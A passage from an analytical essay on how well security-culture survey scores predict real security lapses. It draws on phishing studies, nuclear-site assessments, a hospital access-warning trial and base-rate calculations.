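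People also break rules for reasons they consider responsible. *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) analysed 118 interviews with employees of a large multinational. It found that security-conscious staff who thought they couldn't follow the official policy and still do their jobs had devised their own protections instead, usually without the security department or senior managers knowing. The paper calls this "shadow security" and describes it as the best compromise staff could find between getting the work done and managing the risks they understood.

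For example, a team might need to share a restricted file with a colleague whose access request will take three days. The team leader puts it on an encrypted memory stick, hands it over in person and wipes the stick afterwards. Everyone involved could honestly say that the team takes security seriously, but an auditor would record a violation. The violation could be serious, because the leader may not know why the rule exists or what else is on the colleague's laptop.

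The evidence for shadow security comes from interviews rather than observation, so it can't show how common the workarounds are or how much risk they add. But people have little reason to invent their own rule-breaking, so these accounts are easier to believe than claims of perfect compliance. If such cases are common, a site could have a good culture score and many violations without anyone lying. The remedy would be a faster access process, because more training in the importance of security wouldn't address the cause.

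### Do better questions close the gap?

Defenders of surveys can reply that much of this evidence is about badly chosen questions. Their defence has three parts, each with some support, but none removes the problem. A survey can ask how often something happened last month instead of whether people value security. It can ask about colleagues, which is less threatening than asking people to report their own lapses. And an organisation usually wants to know about teams, whose averages should be steadier than one person's answer.

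The case for specific questions is the strongest. It fits Ajzen and Fishbein's review and the SeBIS results, and in the study by Wash and colleagues, the behaviours people could report were mostly specific and regular. Sawaya and colleagues took the idea further by turning widely recommended security advice into 20 statements about how often respondents follow it. They compared the answers with browser data from 672 people on three habits: clearing the browsing history, separating activities between browsers or profiles, and keeping the operating system up to date.

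Their scale predicted all three better than SeBIS did. The improvement was 6% to 9%, measured by how often a model ranks someone with the habit above someone without it. If SeBIS ranked 60 of every 100 such pairs correctly, the longer scale would rank 64 to 69 correctly. The gain is worth four extra questions, but an organisation would still misjudge many individuals. Allowing people to answer "not applicable", as the IAEA's form does, also helped.

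A question can also be too specific. Redmiles and colleagues asked about one program and showed respondents the exact message, yet the answers did not reflect the effect of the restart or the wording. Removing careless respondents did not help here, although it did make answers about computer crashes agree better with the records. People seem able to report deliberate routines, but they are much worse at reporting which small feature of a situation would change their minds, so a survey is a poor way to choose between two designs for a warning message.

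General self-descriptions can sometimes be informative too. Bhagavatula, Bauer and Kapadia (2020), in *What breach?*, examined the browsing records of 303 people and found that those who had rated their own security awareness higher were more likely to have read about at least one of six major security incidents. Only 16% of participants had opened a page about any of the incidents, and only 15 of the 59 people probably affected by the breach at the credit-reporting company Equifax had read about it. But reading the news is an easy and harmless behaviour, and the records came only from home computers, which participants estimated covered 57% of their browsing.

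There is less direct evidence for asking staff about their colleagues. In the study by Redmiles and colleagues, respondents' advice to a friend was further from the records than their answers about themselves. That doesn't settle whether people describe others accurately, because respondents weren't asked what the friend did. Staff can answer "Would you tell a colleague to report a lost badge?" by repeating the rule, but to answer "When did someone here last report a lost badge late?" they have to recall what they observed. None of these security studies asked staff to describe their colleagues' conduct and then checked the answers against logs.

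The closest test is Cooper and Phillips's study of packaging workers, mentioned earlier, *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship*. In it, 48 trained employees watched their own workgroups for 10 to 20 minutes a day and recorded a behaviour as safe only if everyone in the group was doing it safely. Workers' perceptions of how important safety training was at the plant predicted this observed behaviour, so survey answers can be related to what people do. However, the questionnaire had seven scales, and the paper's summary describes only this one as predictive.

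When the plant repeated the survey a year later, changes in scores correlated with changes in behaviour at 0.56, which was not statistically significant. A correlation that strong fails the usual test only if there are about a dozen groups or fewer, so the result is compatible with anything from no relation to a close one. The response rate had also fallen from 69% to 35%, and observers had replaced the behaviours on their checklist that everyone had mastered with new ones. A manager would need more teams and an unchanged checklist to tell whether a rising score reflects better conduct.

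Averaging cancels out individual errors, but errors that respondents share remain no matter how many people respond. The survey by Redmiles and colleagues had about 2,000 respondents, and its median answer was still one category too fast.

Such errors would not distort a comparison of teams if they were the same in every team, but the studies of effort give a reason to doubt that they are. Suppose two teams care equally about security and have the same score, but one can get access to a restricted file in ten minutes while the other has to wait two days. The second team will probably break the rules more often. Its average attitude score would not show this, but its responses to a statement such as "I can get the access I need in time to do my work" might. Managers could also use those responses to find problems to fix, even if the responses turn out to predict nothing.

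## How scores compare with security lapses and violations

Only three published studies appear to have compared the culture score of a team, site or company with a separate record of its security performance. A company that sells a culture survey has also done such research. All of this research used simulated phishing, and there seems to be no published comparison of group scores with audit results or access violations. This section covers only security, not safety.

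Studies of individuals are easier to find, but they can't show whether a team's score is informative. In *Response to a phishing attack*, Bayl-Smith, Taib and colleagues describe a test at a financial institution in which each employee was sent one of five fake emails at random. A survey then asked 2,918 people how serious they thought the threat was and how well they could deal with it. Because the survey came after the test, clicking on a link in the email may have changed people's answers.

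### Phishing tests at 510 organisations

The largest comparison covers 83,269 employees at 510 organisations. In *The impact of formal and informal organizational norms on susceptibility to phishing*, Petrič and Roer (2022) combined survey answers with two lapses in phishing tests, clicking on a link and entering personal information on a fake website. Software recorded both lapses, which limits common-method bias. The analysis also separated differences between organisations from differences between individual employees.

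The survey answers concerned four kinds of norm, or ideas about how people should or do behave:

| Norm | What it means | Relation to phishing lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | The organisation's official rules | Among the strongest |
| Injunctive | What colleagues approve or disapprove of | Among the strongest, when colleagues share the norm |
| Personal | What the employee feels obliged to do | Weak |
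| Descriptive | What colleagues actually do | Can have the opposite of the intended effect |

The weak result for personal norms matches the US nuclear safety survey, in which statements about personal responsibility were the weakest predictors. The result for descriptive norms complicates the case for asking staff what happens around them. An employee who believes everyone else is careful may relax, expecting a colleague to spot and report a bad email. A survey designer should therefore score "People here check links before clicking" separately from "People here would object if I ignored a security rule", and test each against recorded lapses and violations.

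Even the strongest of several effects can be small. With 510 organisations, a correlation of about 0.09 between an organisation's score and its failure rate would pass the usual test of statistical significance but would account for less than 1% of the variance in failure rates. Organisations with strict rules may also differ in other ways, such as how much they train staff or how difficult their test emails are. The study is good evidence that some survey answers are related to observed lapses across organisations, but a board would need to know how strong the relation is for its own survey before relying on the score.

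Roer also founded CLTRe, a culture-survey company that KnowBe4 bought in 2019. KnowBe4 sells the survey as well as phishing tests and security training. This commercial connection makes a test by somebody else more valuable, but it is no reason to dismiss the findings.

### Higher scores and worse behaviour

The closest thing to such a test is de Bruin's (2022) master's thesis, *Individual and Contextual Variables of Cyber Security Behaviour*, which used data supplied by KnowBe4. De Bruin found that higher culture scores mostly went with worse behaviour in phishing tests. The phishing results covered 9,468 people, each of whom had received at least five simulated emails between 2019 and 2021.

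De Bruin gave people up to five points for each of their first five emails. They earned one point each for not clicking the link, not entering data and not replying. Reporting the email earned two more points, but only if the person had avoided all three mistakes. Someone who ignored an email therefore got three points, and someone who clicked but did nothing else got two.

Someone who ignored all five emails would score 15 points, and someone who reported all five would score 25. The average was 15.73, which appears to be a total across the five emails. Reporting an email instead of ignoring it changed the score twice as much as clicking its link did, so the result depends heavily on who reported. If some employers had no convenient reporting button, their staff would have looked less secure even if they never clicked on anything.

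The thesis tested six parts of the culture survey one at a time, then put them into a combined model:

| Part of the survey | Higher score, tested alone | Higher score, in the combined model |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes to security | Worse behaviour | Better behaviour |
| Cognition (understanding of security) | Worse behaviour | Worse behaviour |
| Communication about security | Unclear | Unclear |
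| Compliance with policy | Worse behaviour | Worse behaviour |
| Norms | Worse behaviour | Left out |
| Understanding of responsibilities | No significant relation | Better behaviour |

The results for communication are unclear because the thesis calls the relation negative in one chapter and positive in another.

The combined model accounted for 10.8% of the variance in behaviour, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.33. That looks respectable beside the safety studies, but it doesn't show how well an overall culture score predicts behaviour. The model could weight compliance scores negatively and responsibilities scores positively. An overall score adds the two together, so their relations with behaviour partly cancel out.

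De Bruin suggests that some organisations get secure behaviour through fear of sanctions, which could leave staff behaving well but resenting security. Staff may also say they want to comply without knowing what compliance involves. These explanations are plausible, but the thesis didn't test them.

Differences between industries could also produce this result, as in the safety comparisons that mixed safe and dangerous work. About two-thirds of the sample worked in financial services, where the average behaviour score was 14.95, or in technology, where it was 16.25. If financial firms also had higher culture scores than technology companies, perhaps because regulators make them talk about security more, that alone could link higher culture scores to worse behaviour. The tests of individual parts of the survey did not adjust for industry.

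Differences in the test emails could have a similar effect, since an employer that takes security seriously may send harder ones. The thesis also used ordinary regression, which treats each person as an independent observation. If everyone at a company has the same culture score, 500 of its employees add much less information about culture than 500 companies would, so the results look more certain than they are.

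Knowledge tests gave more consistent results than the culture survey, but they predicted very little. Higher scores in each of the seven areas of a security knowledge assessment were associated with better behaviour, yet together the scores explained only 1.7% of the variance in behaviour. The number of training sessions people had taken had no detectable relation with their behaviour. Similarly, in the US hospital system, recent training made little difference to who failed a phishing test.

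The analysis by Petrič and Roer deserves more weight because it properly handled the difference between people and organisations. The thesis is still a useful warning that higher scores may go with worse security. A company can check this with its own data before buying another survey, provided every team has received the same emails and has the same way of reporting them.

### KnowBe4's claim about credentials

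KnowBe4 claims a much larger difference, with employees of organisations with a poor security culture 52 times as likely to share their credentials as employees of organisations with a good one. "Sharing" here means typing a username and password into a fake website during a phishing test, not lending a password to a colleague.

A ratio of this size can depend on very few people. If 2.6% of employees in the group with the worst culture enter their passwords, compared with 0.05% in the group with the best, the ratio is 52. In a best group of 10,000 employees, that 0.05% is five people, and five more would halve the ratio to 26. Even in the worst group, more than 97% of employees would not have entered their passwords.

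The comparison is also between organisations at the two ends of the scale, whereas most score in the middle. It is therefore weak evidence about whether a company that scores 74 out of 100 is safer than one that scores 70, and it cannot show that raising a score reduces the number of stolen passwords. Organisations with good scores may have trained their staff for longer, and staff who have seen many fake login pages will recognise the next one whatever they think of their employer.

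The design therefore supports a claim that credential sharing and culture scores were related among KnowBe4's customers, but not the implied promise that improving its culture will cut a customer's risk by a factor of 52. The thesis doesn't disprove the claim either, since entering data affected only part of its behaviour score. An independent analyst could settle much of this by publishing the number of people in each group, the failure rates and the results for the organisations in between.

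### Two countries at DNV

DNV, the consultancy that assessed Norway's rail administration, has also tried a culture assessment on its own staff. For *When Technology Isn't Enough*, Bach, Pedersen and colleagues (2025) surveyed and interviewed employees in two countries. They chose the countries because one had generally done better than others in DNV's phishing tests and the other worse, and nobody knew why.

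The strong and weak performers chosen for comparison had similar overall culture profiles, although a difference should have been easy to see if culture explained the gap between them. In both countries, staff were well aware of phishing and regarded cybersecurity as a business priority, but few knew what was in the company's policies or where to find them.

The survey could easily have missed a real difference of less than about half a standard deviation, because only about 173 people responded in the first country (67% of 258) and about 34 in the second (30% of 113). The phishing results were for whole countries, whereas the survey covered one business area in the first country and several units from another in the second. Some units took part because their managers had expressed interest, so they may not have been typical.

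The response rate in the second country may have been low because staff there were cautious. They had a policy against links in emails, and some mistook the survey invitation for phishing. If the most careful employees deleted the invitation, the survey left out the people whose behaviour was best. An emailed survey can therefore give a vigilant office a misleadingly low score. An organisation could avoid this by announcing the survey at a meeting or posting it on an internal website.

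Bach and colleagues suggest that this policy may have contributed to stronger phishing performance, although they had chosen the second country because its performance was weaker. They don't resolve this contradiction. The phishing tests also came before the survey, so the researchers were trying to explain past results and can't show whether a score predicts later ones.

Interviews were more useful for finding problems. Most employees saw phishing as the main threat and were unsure how to handle other kinds of incident. They usually took concerns to their line manager, but often didn't know what happened next. A team could therefore do well in phishing tests and still respond badly to a stolen laptop or a colleague copying files.

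### Nuclear assessments without inspection results

Nuclear security should be a good field for comparing scores with audits, because operators assess culture at the same sites that regulators inspect. Indonesia's nuclear agency, BATAN, has done more than most to assess its culture. It ran a trial in 2012 and a second assessment in 2015, this time using all four of the IAEA's methods. *Conducting Nuclear Security Culture Self-Assessments in Nuclear Research Facilities* (Antariksawan, Khairul and colleagues, 2018) describes the results from a research reactor, a fuel facility and a radioactive waste facility on one site.

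The survey had 277 respondents, about 52% of the staff. Its 30 statements covered 12 aspects of security culture, which the team chose partly because a questionnaire could assess them fairly easily. The average score was 5.25 out of 7. Eleven aspects scored green on the IAEA's scale, and one, motivation, scored yellow at 4.60.

Interviews helped explain the yellow result. Most interviewees thought there was no clear system of rewards for good security work, and staff wanted managers to spend more time talking to them about security. Researchers and administrative staff gave lower scores than guards and managers did, and some of them thought security was the guards' job. BATAN could act on these findings without knowing whether they predicted security performance.

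Antariksawan and colleagues report no comparison of survey scores with inspection results, audit findings or security incidents. The assessment team reviewed documents and had unseen observers watch a training exercise, but used these mainly to supplement the survey. It didn't publish a separate rating of how well staff performed in the exercise, which would have been the closest measure of a security outcome.

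Comparing the three facilities would have shown little, because their average scores were almost identical and a correlation across only three sites has to be stronger than 0.99 to be statistically significant. BATAN would have learned more by comparing many smaller teams, or by following the same facilities over several assessments.

Antariksawan and colleagues also summarise nuclear surveys in other countries:

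| Country | Who took part | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria, 2014 | The Kozloduy power plant gave a survey to 600 staff, about 15% of the total, and interviewed 20 more | The assessment revealed areas to improve and itself improved security |
| South Korea | 858 people who worked at nuclear power plants | Security awareness rose with age until people reached their fifties |
| Hungary | Staff of a nuclear instrument company, in a preliminary survey | Staff responded positively |

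None of these results comes from comparing culture scores with inspection findings. The Bulgarian claim is the closest to one about security performance, but showing that an assessment improved security would require measuring security before and after it. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation treats organisational culture as one of the principles for judging a site's security, but it also does not appear to have published a comparison of culture scores with inspection ratings.

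A later case at BATAN shows how hard it can be to find the right outcome to compare with survey scores. In 2020 Indonesian police investigated radioactive material at a housing complex about 4.5 km from the research reactor. The Jakarta Post's *More radioactive substances found at South Tangerang housing complex* (2020) reports that police found caesium-137 in a house that had belonged to a late BATAN employee, and named a current employee as a suspect for illegally possessing radioactive substances. BenarNews' *Indonesian Police* reports that police also found two cylinders in the homes of two current employees, one of depleted uranium weighing about 4.5 kg and the other empty.

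These discoveries don't show that the mostly green survey of 2015 was wrong. Officials said the contamination at the complex had not come from the reactor, and the reports don't link any of the material to the facilities in the survey or establish when anyone took it home. If someone took it 20 years earlier, that would be weak evidence about the culture in 2015, and an analyst who counted it as a 2020 incident would be matching the score with the wrong period.

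### What officials knew at Peach Bottom and Y-12

Two American security failures show that the official record can be as unreliable as a survey. Neither case has a published culture score to compare with what happened, so both are evidence about warnings other than survey scores.

Guards at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania were sleeping in the room where they waited to respond to an attack. In March 2007 a former manager at Wackenhut, the company that supplied the guards, reported this in a letter to the nuclear regulator, the NRC. The NRC passed the concern to the plant's operator, Exelon, which investigated and could not confirm it. Meanwhile, a guard had filmed his sleeping colleagues, and a television station broadcast the video that September. NRC inspectors then found that guards had been inattentive on several occasions, and the agency later proposed a fine of $65,000.

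A researcher who collected the plant's record in August 2007 would have found an allegation that Exelon couldn't confirm. If the guards had scored poorly on a culture survey that summer, the researcher might have counted the score as a false alarm. After the broadcast, the same score would have counted as a correct warning because the regulator knew more about the guards' behaviour, even though the behaviour itself had not changed.

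Staff clearly had information that the formal checks missed, which is a reason to ask them but doesn't prove that a survey would have worked. The guards who were asleep had a strong incentive to give favourable answers, and a plant-wide average would have hidden a problem in one room. Questioning guards on each shift directly, backed by unannounced visits, would have had a better chance of finding it.

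On 28 July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences of the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee and reached the outside of the building that stores highly enriched uranium. The Department of Energy's inspector general reported the following month that guards had responded poorly to alarms and that contractors had failed to maintain important security equipment. Staff had become used to false alarms, and a camera that covered part of the area had been broken for months.

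Federal officials at the site knew that equipment was waiting for repair. Some told the inspector general that they felt unable to intervene because the department had adopted a policy of relying more on contractors to monitor their own performance. Counting the broken cameras and tracking how long they had been broken would have given a better warning than the contractors' assurances, without requiring a survey.

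The inspector general reported in 2004 that some guards at Y-12 had seen the planned scenarios before a mock attack the previous year, which made the results unreliable. A few weeks after the 2012 break-in at the site, an inspector found a copy of a forthcoming knowledge test for guards, with the answers, in a patrol vehicle. If teams with advance notice do better, a correlation between survey scores and test results may reflect who saw the material beforehand more than it reflects culture.

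### Access violations and the hospital warning trial

No published study seems to have averaged each team's survey answers and compared them with later violations in access logs. The computer-use studies in the previous section compared individuals' answers with recorded behaviour, mostly on home computers, and didn't measure unauthorised access at work.

Hospitals have some of the best data on such violations. Their staff can open many patients' records but may look only at those they need for their work. John Jiang, Nick Culbertson and Ge Bai studied 444 employees of a large academic medical centre in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access to Protected Health Information* (2022). Software had identified each of them as having opened patient records without authorisation in the first seven months of 2018. The hospital emailed a warning to 219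 of them on the night of the violation, and the other 225 received none.

| | Warned by email | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Opened records without authorisation again | 4 | 90 |
| Share who did so again | 2% | 40% |

The journal describes the trial as nonrandomised, so the groups may have differed in ways that affected the result. Culbertson also ran Protenus, a company that sells software for detecting such violations. Even so, small differences between the groups could not easily explain a gap between 2% and 40%. The most likely reason is that employees learned somebody was checking.

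The trial can't show that warnings changed anyone's attitude to privacy. Some employees may have just become more careful to avoid getting caught, such as by asking a colleague to open the record. The trial also took place at only one hospital. Most of the violations that such software finds are probably acts of curiosity, such as looking up a neighbour or relative, and an emailed warning might not stop a spy or a thief.

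The result still matters to someone choosing between a survey and better monitoring, because the hospital substantially changed recorded behaviour without measuring culture. It also found that 40% of those who had broken the rule once and received no warning broke it again, which makes them a group worth monitoring. To be as useful for deciding whom to monitor, a culture survey would need to identify people or teams with a similarly high rate of violations.

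Warnings like those in the trial can also distort a comparison of culture scores with access logs if only some teams receive them. Suppose two hospital departments each have 20 employees who open a record without authorisation, and only one department sends warnings. If the trial's rates apply, about eight employees will do it again in the department without warnings, and probably none or one in the other. The department that sends warnings will have fewer repeat violations even if its culture score is worse. Anyone comparing scores with logs therefore has to check that every team had the same monitoring and the same response to a first violation.

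### Why there is so little direct evidence

Secrecy is the most obvious obstacle. BATAN published its 2015 results only in general terms to protect confidential information, and the assessors who read its security documents had to agree not to disclose them. In the United States, the NRC publishes detailed findings about nuclear safety but withholds most details of security weaknesses. There are good reasons for this, since a list of poorly guarded sites would help an attacker, but it means the outside researchers who tested safety scores can't easily repeat the work for security.

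The industries where security matters most also have too few sites for a reliable test. If the true correlation between culture scores and security failures were -0.27, the same as the 2011 average in the US nuclear safety study, researchers would need about 105 sites for an 80% chance of detecting it. That study had only 63, even though it covered nearly every nuclear plant in the country. Combining countries would provide more sites but would mix languages, regulators and definitions of an incident.

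Serious security failures are rarer still. If each of those 63 sites had a 1% chance of a serious intrusion each year, it would take about 16 years to collect ten cases, and the early surveys would be out of date by then. Phishing tests avoid this problem because an employer can send thousands of them in a month. That probably explains why all the direct evidence is about phishing, even though clicking a link is a very different failure from walking past a guard or stealing nuclear material.

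Ownership of the records may be the hardest obstacle to remove. The organisation that receives a culture score usually also decides what counts as an incident, and its managers gain little from showing that their good score was misleading. Survey suppliers have a similar conflict of interest, because a correlation near zero would hurt sales. BATAN and DNV assessed themselves, and KnowBe4 holds both the survey answers and the phishing results that an independent researcher would need. Unfavourable comparisons can easily stay unpublished, so the few available results may be more favourable than is typical.

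A regulator could do much of this research without revealing anything sensitive. It could collect scores before inspections, withhold them from the inspectors, and have a separate analyst compare them with the findings. Publishing the number of sites, the overall correlation and its margin of error would not show an attacker which site to choose. The regulator could combine several years of inspections to make up for the small number of sites, as long as the analyst treated repeat visits to a site as related, not independent.

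## How much weight a score deserves when lapses are rare

To estimate how many low-scoring teams will have a serious lapse, a security lead needs the base rate as well as the correlation between scores and lapses. The base rate is how often such lapses occur across all teams, whatever their scores. The calculation below is about security lapses in invented teams, but its correlation comes from safety research because security research has no comparable figure.

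### From a correlation to a list of teams

Suppose a company has survey scores and lapse records for 1,000 team-years, such as 1,000 teams over one year. The company flags the teams with the worst scores for a closer look. Every input is an assumption:

| Input | Assumed value | Reason for choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 5% of teams have a serious lapse in the year after the survey | Invented |
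| Correlation between score and lapse risk | 0.25 in size, with better scores going with lower risk | Close to the results for later injuries and reactor shutdowns |
| Distribution | Scores and risk both follow a bell curve | Makes the calculation simple |
| Rule | Flag the worst-scoring 20% | Invented, to match what auditors could visit |

"Risk" here includes everything that leads to a lapse, even luck, and the 5% of teams with the highest risk have a lapse. The rule ranks teams because, as Morrow and colleagues note, nobody has established a threshold for a "healthy" safety culture.

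The calculation has four steps:

1. On a bell curve, the worst 20% of scores are on average 1.40 standard deviations below the mean.
2. With a correlation of 0.25, those teams' average risk is 0.35 standard deviations above the mean (0.25 × 1.40).
3. A team has a lapse if its risk is more than 1.64 standard deviations above the mean. The average flagged team is therefore 1.29 short of that line, instead of 1.64.
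4. Risk varies slightly less among flagged teams than among all teams. Allowing for this, about 9% of them cross the line.

| | Serious lapse | No serious lapse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 182 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 32 | 768 | 800 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

A flagged team is more than twice as likely to have a lapse as an unflagged one (9% versus 4%). But only 18 of the 50 lapses occur in flagged teams, and 182 of the 200 flags are false alarms.

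The rule can still be worth using. If auditors have time for 200 visits, they will reach about 10 of the 50 teams heading for a lapse by choosing at random, compared with 18 by using the scores. Reaching 18 at random would take nearly 370 visits. The survey therefore saves about 170 visits, provided that a visit can find the problem and the auditors have no better information, such as last year's violations.

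The result changes with the assumed correlation:

| Correlation | Lapses among the 200 flagged teams | Lapses among the 800 others | Share of lapses caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 (5%) | 40 (5%) | 20% |
| 0.10 | 13 (7%) | 37 (5%) | 26% |
| 0.25 | 18 (9%) | 32 (4%) | 37% |
| 0.40 | 25 (12%) | 25 (3%) | 49% |

Even at 0.40, which would be excellent by the standards of the safety studies, the rule misses half the lapses, and seven in eight of its flags are false alarms.

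These correlations are with underlying risk, which nobody can observe. If the record shows only whether each team had a lapse, a correlation of 0.25 with risk will appear as about 0.12. A supplier that reports a correlation of 0.25 with a yes-or-no record at this base rate is in effect claiming a correlation of more than 0.5 with risk. Such a survey would be much better than the one in this example, so a buyer should ask for the data.

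### When the event is much rarer

Now suppose the correlation and the rule stay the same, but the outcome is the theft of a sensitive file, which happens in 1 of every 1,000 team-years. About 0.25% of flagged teams would have a theft, compared with 0.06% of the others.

The flagged teams now have four times the risk of the others, which makes the score look more impressive, but it is less useful as an alarm because 399 of every 400 flags are false. In 10,000 team-years, the company would flag 2,000 teams, and five of the ten thefts would occur in those teams. Increasing the correlation from 0.10 to 0.40 only raises the share of flagged teams with a theft from 0.15% to 0.35%.

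Security screening of individuals has the same problem. National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) examined the use of lie detectors on staff at US nuclear weapons laboratories and similar sites. It calculated what would happen if 10,000 employees took a test and 10 of them were spies:

| Setting of the test | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | False alarms per spy caught |
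|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 of 10 | 1,598 | About 200 |
| Cautious | 2 of 10 | 39 | About 20 |

These results assume an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning the test would rate a random spy as more suspicious than a random loyal employee 90% of the time. The council thought real polygraph screening could not be that accurate. The culture score in the file-theft example would reach only about 0.73 on the same index.

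The National Research Council also found that the base rate affected the number of false alarms far more than the accuracy or setting of the test did. A test that works tolerably on criminal suspects, half of whom may be guilty, produces about 1,000 times as many false alarms per correct detection when only one person in 1,000 is guilty. A culture survey that helps predict clicks on fake emails may likewise be almost useless for predicting espionage.

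The council used bell curves too. It warned against taking its exact figures literally, but expected other realistic curves to give results of the same order of magnitude. The same caution applies to the team calculation. An organisation won't know its true base rate, but it can try a low and a high guess and see whether its decision changes.

False alarms do less harm in a culture survey than in a polygraph test, because a flagged team may only get a visit, whereas a flagged employee may lose their career. If a visit always prevented a lapse that would cost $1 million, visiting a flagged team would be worth up to about $92,000 at the 5% base rate, but only about $2,500 at a base rate of 1 in 1,000. Thefts of sensitive files may cost far more than ordinary lapses, so visits could still be worthwhile.

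A second check can make the list more useful. The council points out that doctors use imperfect screening tests when a more accurate test can follow, and that no such follow-up exists for the polygraph. Security teams can follow up by testing doors and examining access logs. Suppose 60% of teams heading for a lapse fail an unannounced test, compared with 20% of other teams. Of the 200 flagged teams in the first example, about 47 would fail, and 11 of those would be heading for a lapse. The share of listed teams heading for a lapse would rise from 9% to 23%, but seven of the 18 such teams would pass the second check.

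### How uncertain the correlation is

The correlation itself is uncertain. In the nuclear safety study, the overall score had a correlation of -0.27 with the following year's unplanned shutdowns. The usual 95% interval for a correlation takes three steps:

1. Convert 0.27 to a scale on which sampling errors are roughly symmetrical, using the inverse hyperbolic tangent. This gives 0.277.
2. Divide 1 by the square root of the number of sites minus three. For 63 sites, this gives a standard error of 0.129.
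3. Add and subtract 1.96 standard errors, then convert both results back.

The result is the range given earlier, from about -0.49 to -0.02. If those were correlations with lapse risk in the 1,000 team-years, the flagged group would contain 29 of the 50 lapses at -0.49 and 11 at -0.02. Random selection would catch 10. The study is therefore compatible both with a useful screening tool and with one that is barely better than random selection.

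A company that wants to test its own survey needs to know its study's statistical power, which is the chance of detecting a relation of a given size if it really exists. These figures use the ordinary 5% standard for statistical significance and assume a true correlation of 0.25:

| Teams or sites | Power |
|---|---|
| 13 | 13% |
| 30 | 26% |
| 63 | 51% |
| 123 | 80% |

The first row has the same sample size as the offshore safety study by Mearns and colleagues, which Morrow and colleagues describe as underpowered. That study's non-significant results are therefore weak evidence against safety surveys. If the true correlation were 0.10, a study would need about 780 teams to reach 80% power.

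Small studies also exaggerate the relations they detect. With 30 teams, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.36 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation is 0.25, every significant result in the right direction will be too strong.

The table assumes that the outcome varies fairly smoothly, like the share of staff who click on fake emails. A yes-or-no record of lapses contains less information. Detecting a true correlation of 0.25 between score and risk with 80% power would take roughly 560 team-years of data if the base rate of lapses were 5%, and about 11,000 if it were 1 in 1,000. Few organisations will have that much data on serious lapses, so they will have to test their scores against more common failures and accept that the result may not apply to rare ones.

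### Which decisions a score can support

A low score can help an auditor decide where to look first. The auditor must start somewhere, and if the score is misleading, the result is a wasted visit. Answers to individual statements can also help the auditor decide what to ask on arrival.

A security failure at a Japanese nuclear plant illustrates this second use. In September 2020 an operator at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, owned by Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), couldn't find his ID card. He took a colleague's card from a locker, had his own biometric details registered to get through a gate, and reached the main control room. Guards noticed that he didn't look like the photograph but let him pass.

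TEPCO surveys about 3,500 nuclear staff on security culture every year. Its *Summary of the Improvement Action Report on Unauthorized ID Card Use* (2021) combines the yearly results with those of a special survey done after the incident. Staff responsible for protecting nuclear material at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa rated "open atmosphere" and "respect for security" lower than their counterparts at the company's two Fukushima plants did. An auditor with those results could have asked what happens to a guard who stops an employee. Some contract guards later said that TEPCO employees had complained to them and that it was hard to speak up.

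The published summary doesn't separate answers from before and after the incident, so it can't show that the survey gave a warning. The ratings also only partly match other security failures. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa had been taking more than 30 days to repair some broken intrusion detectors, a problem Japan's regulator rated as more serious than the misuse of the card. TEPCO also found weak respect for security at Fukushima Daiichi, which repaired its equipment promptly, so that part of the survey identified the plant with slow repairs much less clearly than repair records did.

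A good score can't justify declaring a site secure. In the first example, about 2% of the best-scoring fifth of teams (four in 200) still have a serious lapse. That is much lower than the 9% among flagged teams, but probably higher than a board would expect after being told the site was secure.

A good score also does not justify relaxing a control. The 2% is the lapse rate with locks, logs and inspections in place, and the calculation does not show what the rate would be without them. The National Research Council warned that overconfidence in the polygraph could lead agencies to relax other protections, which would make a spy who passed the test more dangerous. A survey creates the same risk if managers cut inspections because of a good score.

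The score is least suitable for judging a person. If one member of a flagged team of ten causes each lapse, the chance that a given member will cause one is below 1%, even at the 5% base rate. The council recommended that agencies using polygraph screening treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further, never as grounds for action against an employee. A team's survey average is even weaker evidence about one person because it includes everyone else's answers.

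### When the score becomes a target

All these calculations assume that rewards don't affect how teams answer. Tying a manager's bonus to the score gives the manager a reason to raise it by whatever method is easiest. If a site with 46 respondents scores 4.8 and needs 5.0 for the bonus, ten people answering one point higher on every statement would be enough.

Energage's *The Risks of Incentivizing Engagement Surveys* warns that employees may inflate their ratings when they expect rewards or punishments to follow, managers may press them for good answers, and companies can time a survey to avoid bad news. Energage sells workplace surveys and offers these as general warnings, not documented cases. There seems to be no published case of managers manipulating a security culture score, though those responsible would have little reason to report it.

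Inflated answers weaken a prediction when some teams inflate them more than others. Suppose pressure to answer well adds differences between teams that are as large as the original differences in their scores but unrelated to risk. The correlation with risk would fall from 0.25 to about 0.18, and the flagged group would include 16 lapses instead of 18. That loss is small, but if the managers with the most to hide pushed hardest for good answers, the riskiest teams could disappear from the flagged group while the board saw the average score rise.

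Bonuses for low incident counts can distort the counts against which survey scores are compared. According to *Tying Safety Performance to Incentive Pay Can Backfire*, an opinion article from the human resources association SHRM, the US workplace safety regulator would think a cash bonus for having no recorded injuries could reduce reporting. A company that paid managers for both high culture scores and few security incidents might get both from the managers who pressed staff hardest to give good ratings and not report incidents. The survey would then appear to predict security performance because the same pressure had shaped both measures, as can happen when staff are fearful.

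Rewarding activity instead of results doesn't fully solve the problem. TEPCO reported that managers at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa made 991 observations of work on site in the first three months of 2020, about three per manager per month. Its later investigation found that the managers responsible for physical protection had few opportunities to visit the site and didn't understand the state of the equipment. The observations were part of a nuclear safety programme, and there is no sign that anyone manipulated the count. But a large total for the plant could easily hide that hardly anyone was looking at its security.

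Keeping the score out of bonuses and league tables removes the most obvious reason to manipulate it. Senior managers can still require a response to a low score, such as a visit or a repair, and judge the team's manager on whether that work gets done. Having somebody outside the team run the survey and fix the dates in advance also helps. In a safety culture review in March 2020, TEPCO had general managers assess their own departments and found the results subjective, because the managers had not compared them with objective data.

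## What a culture score can show about insiders

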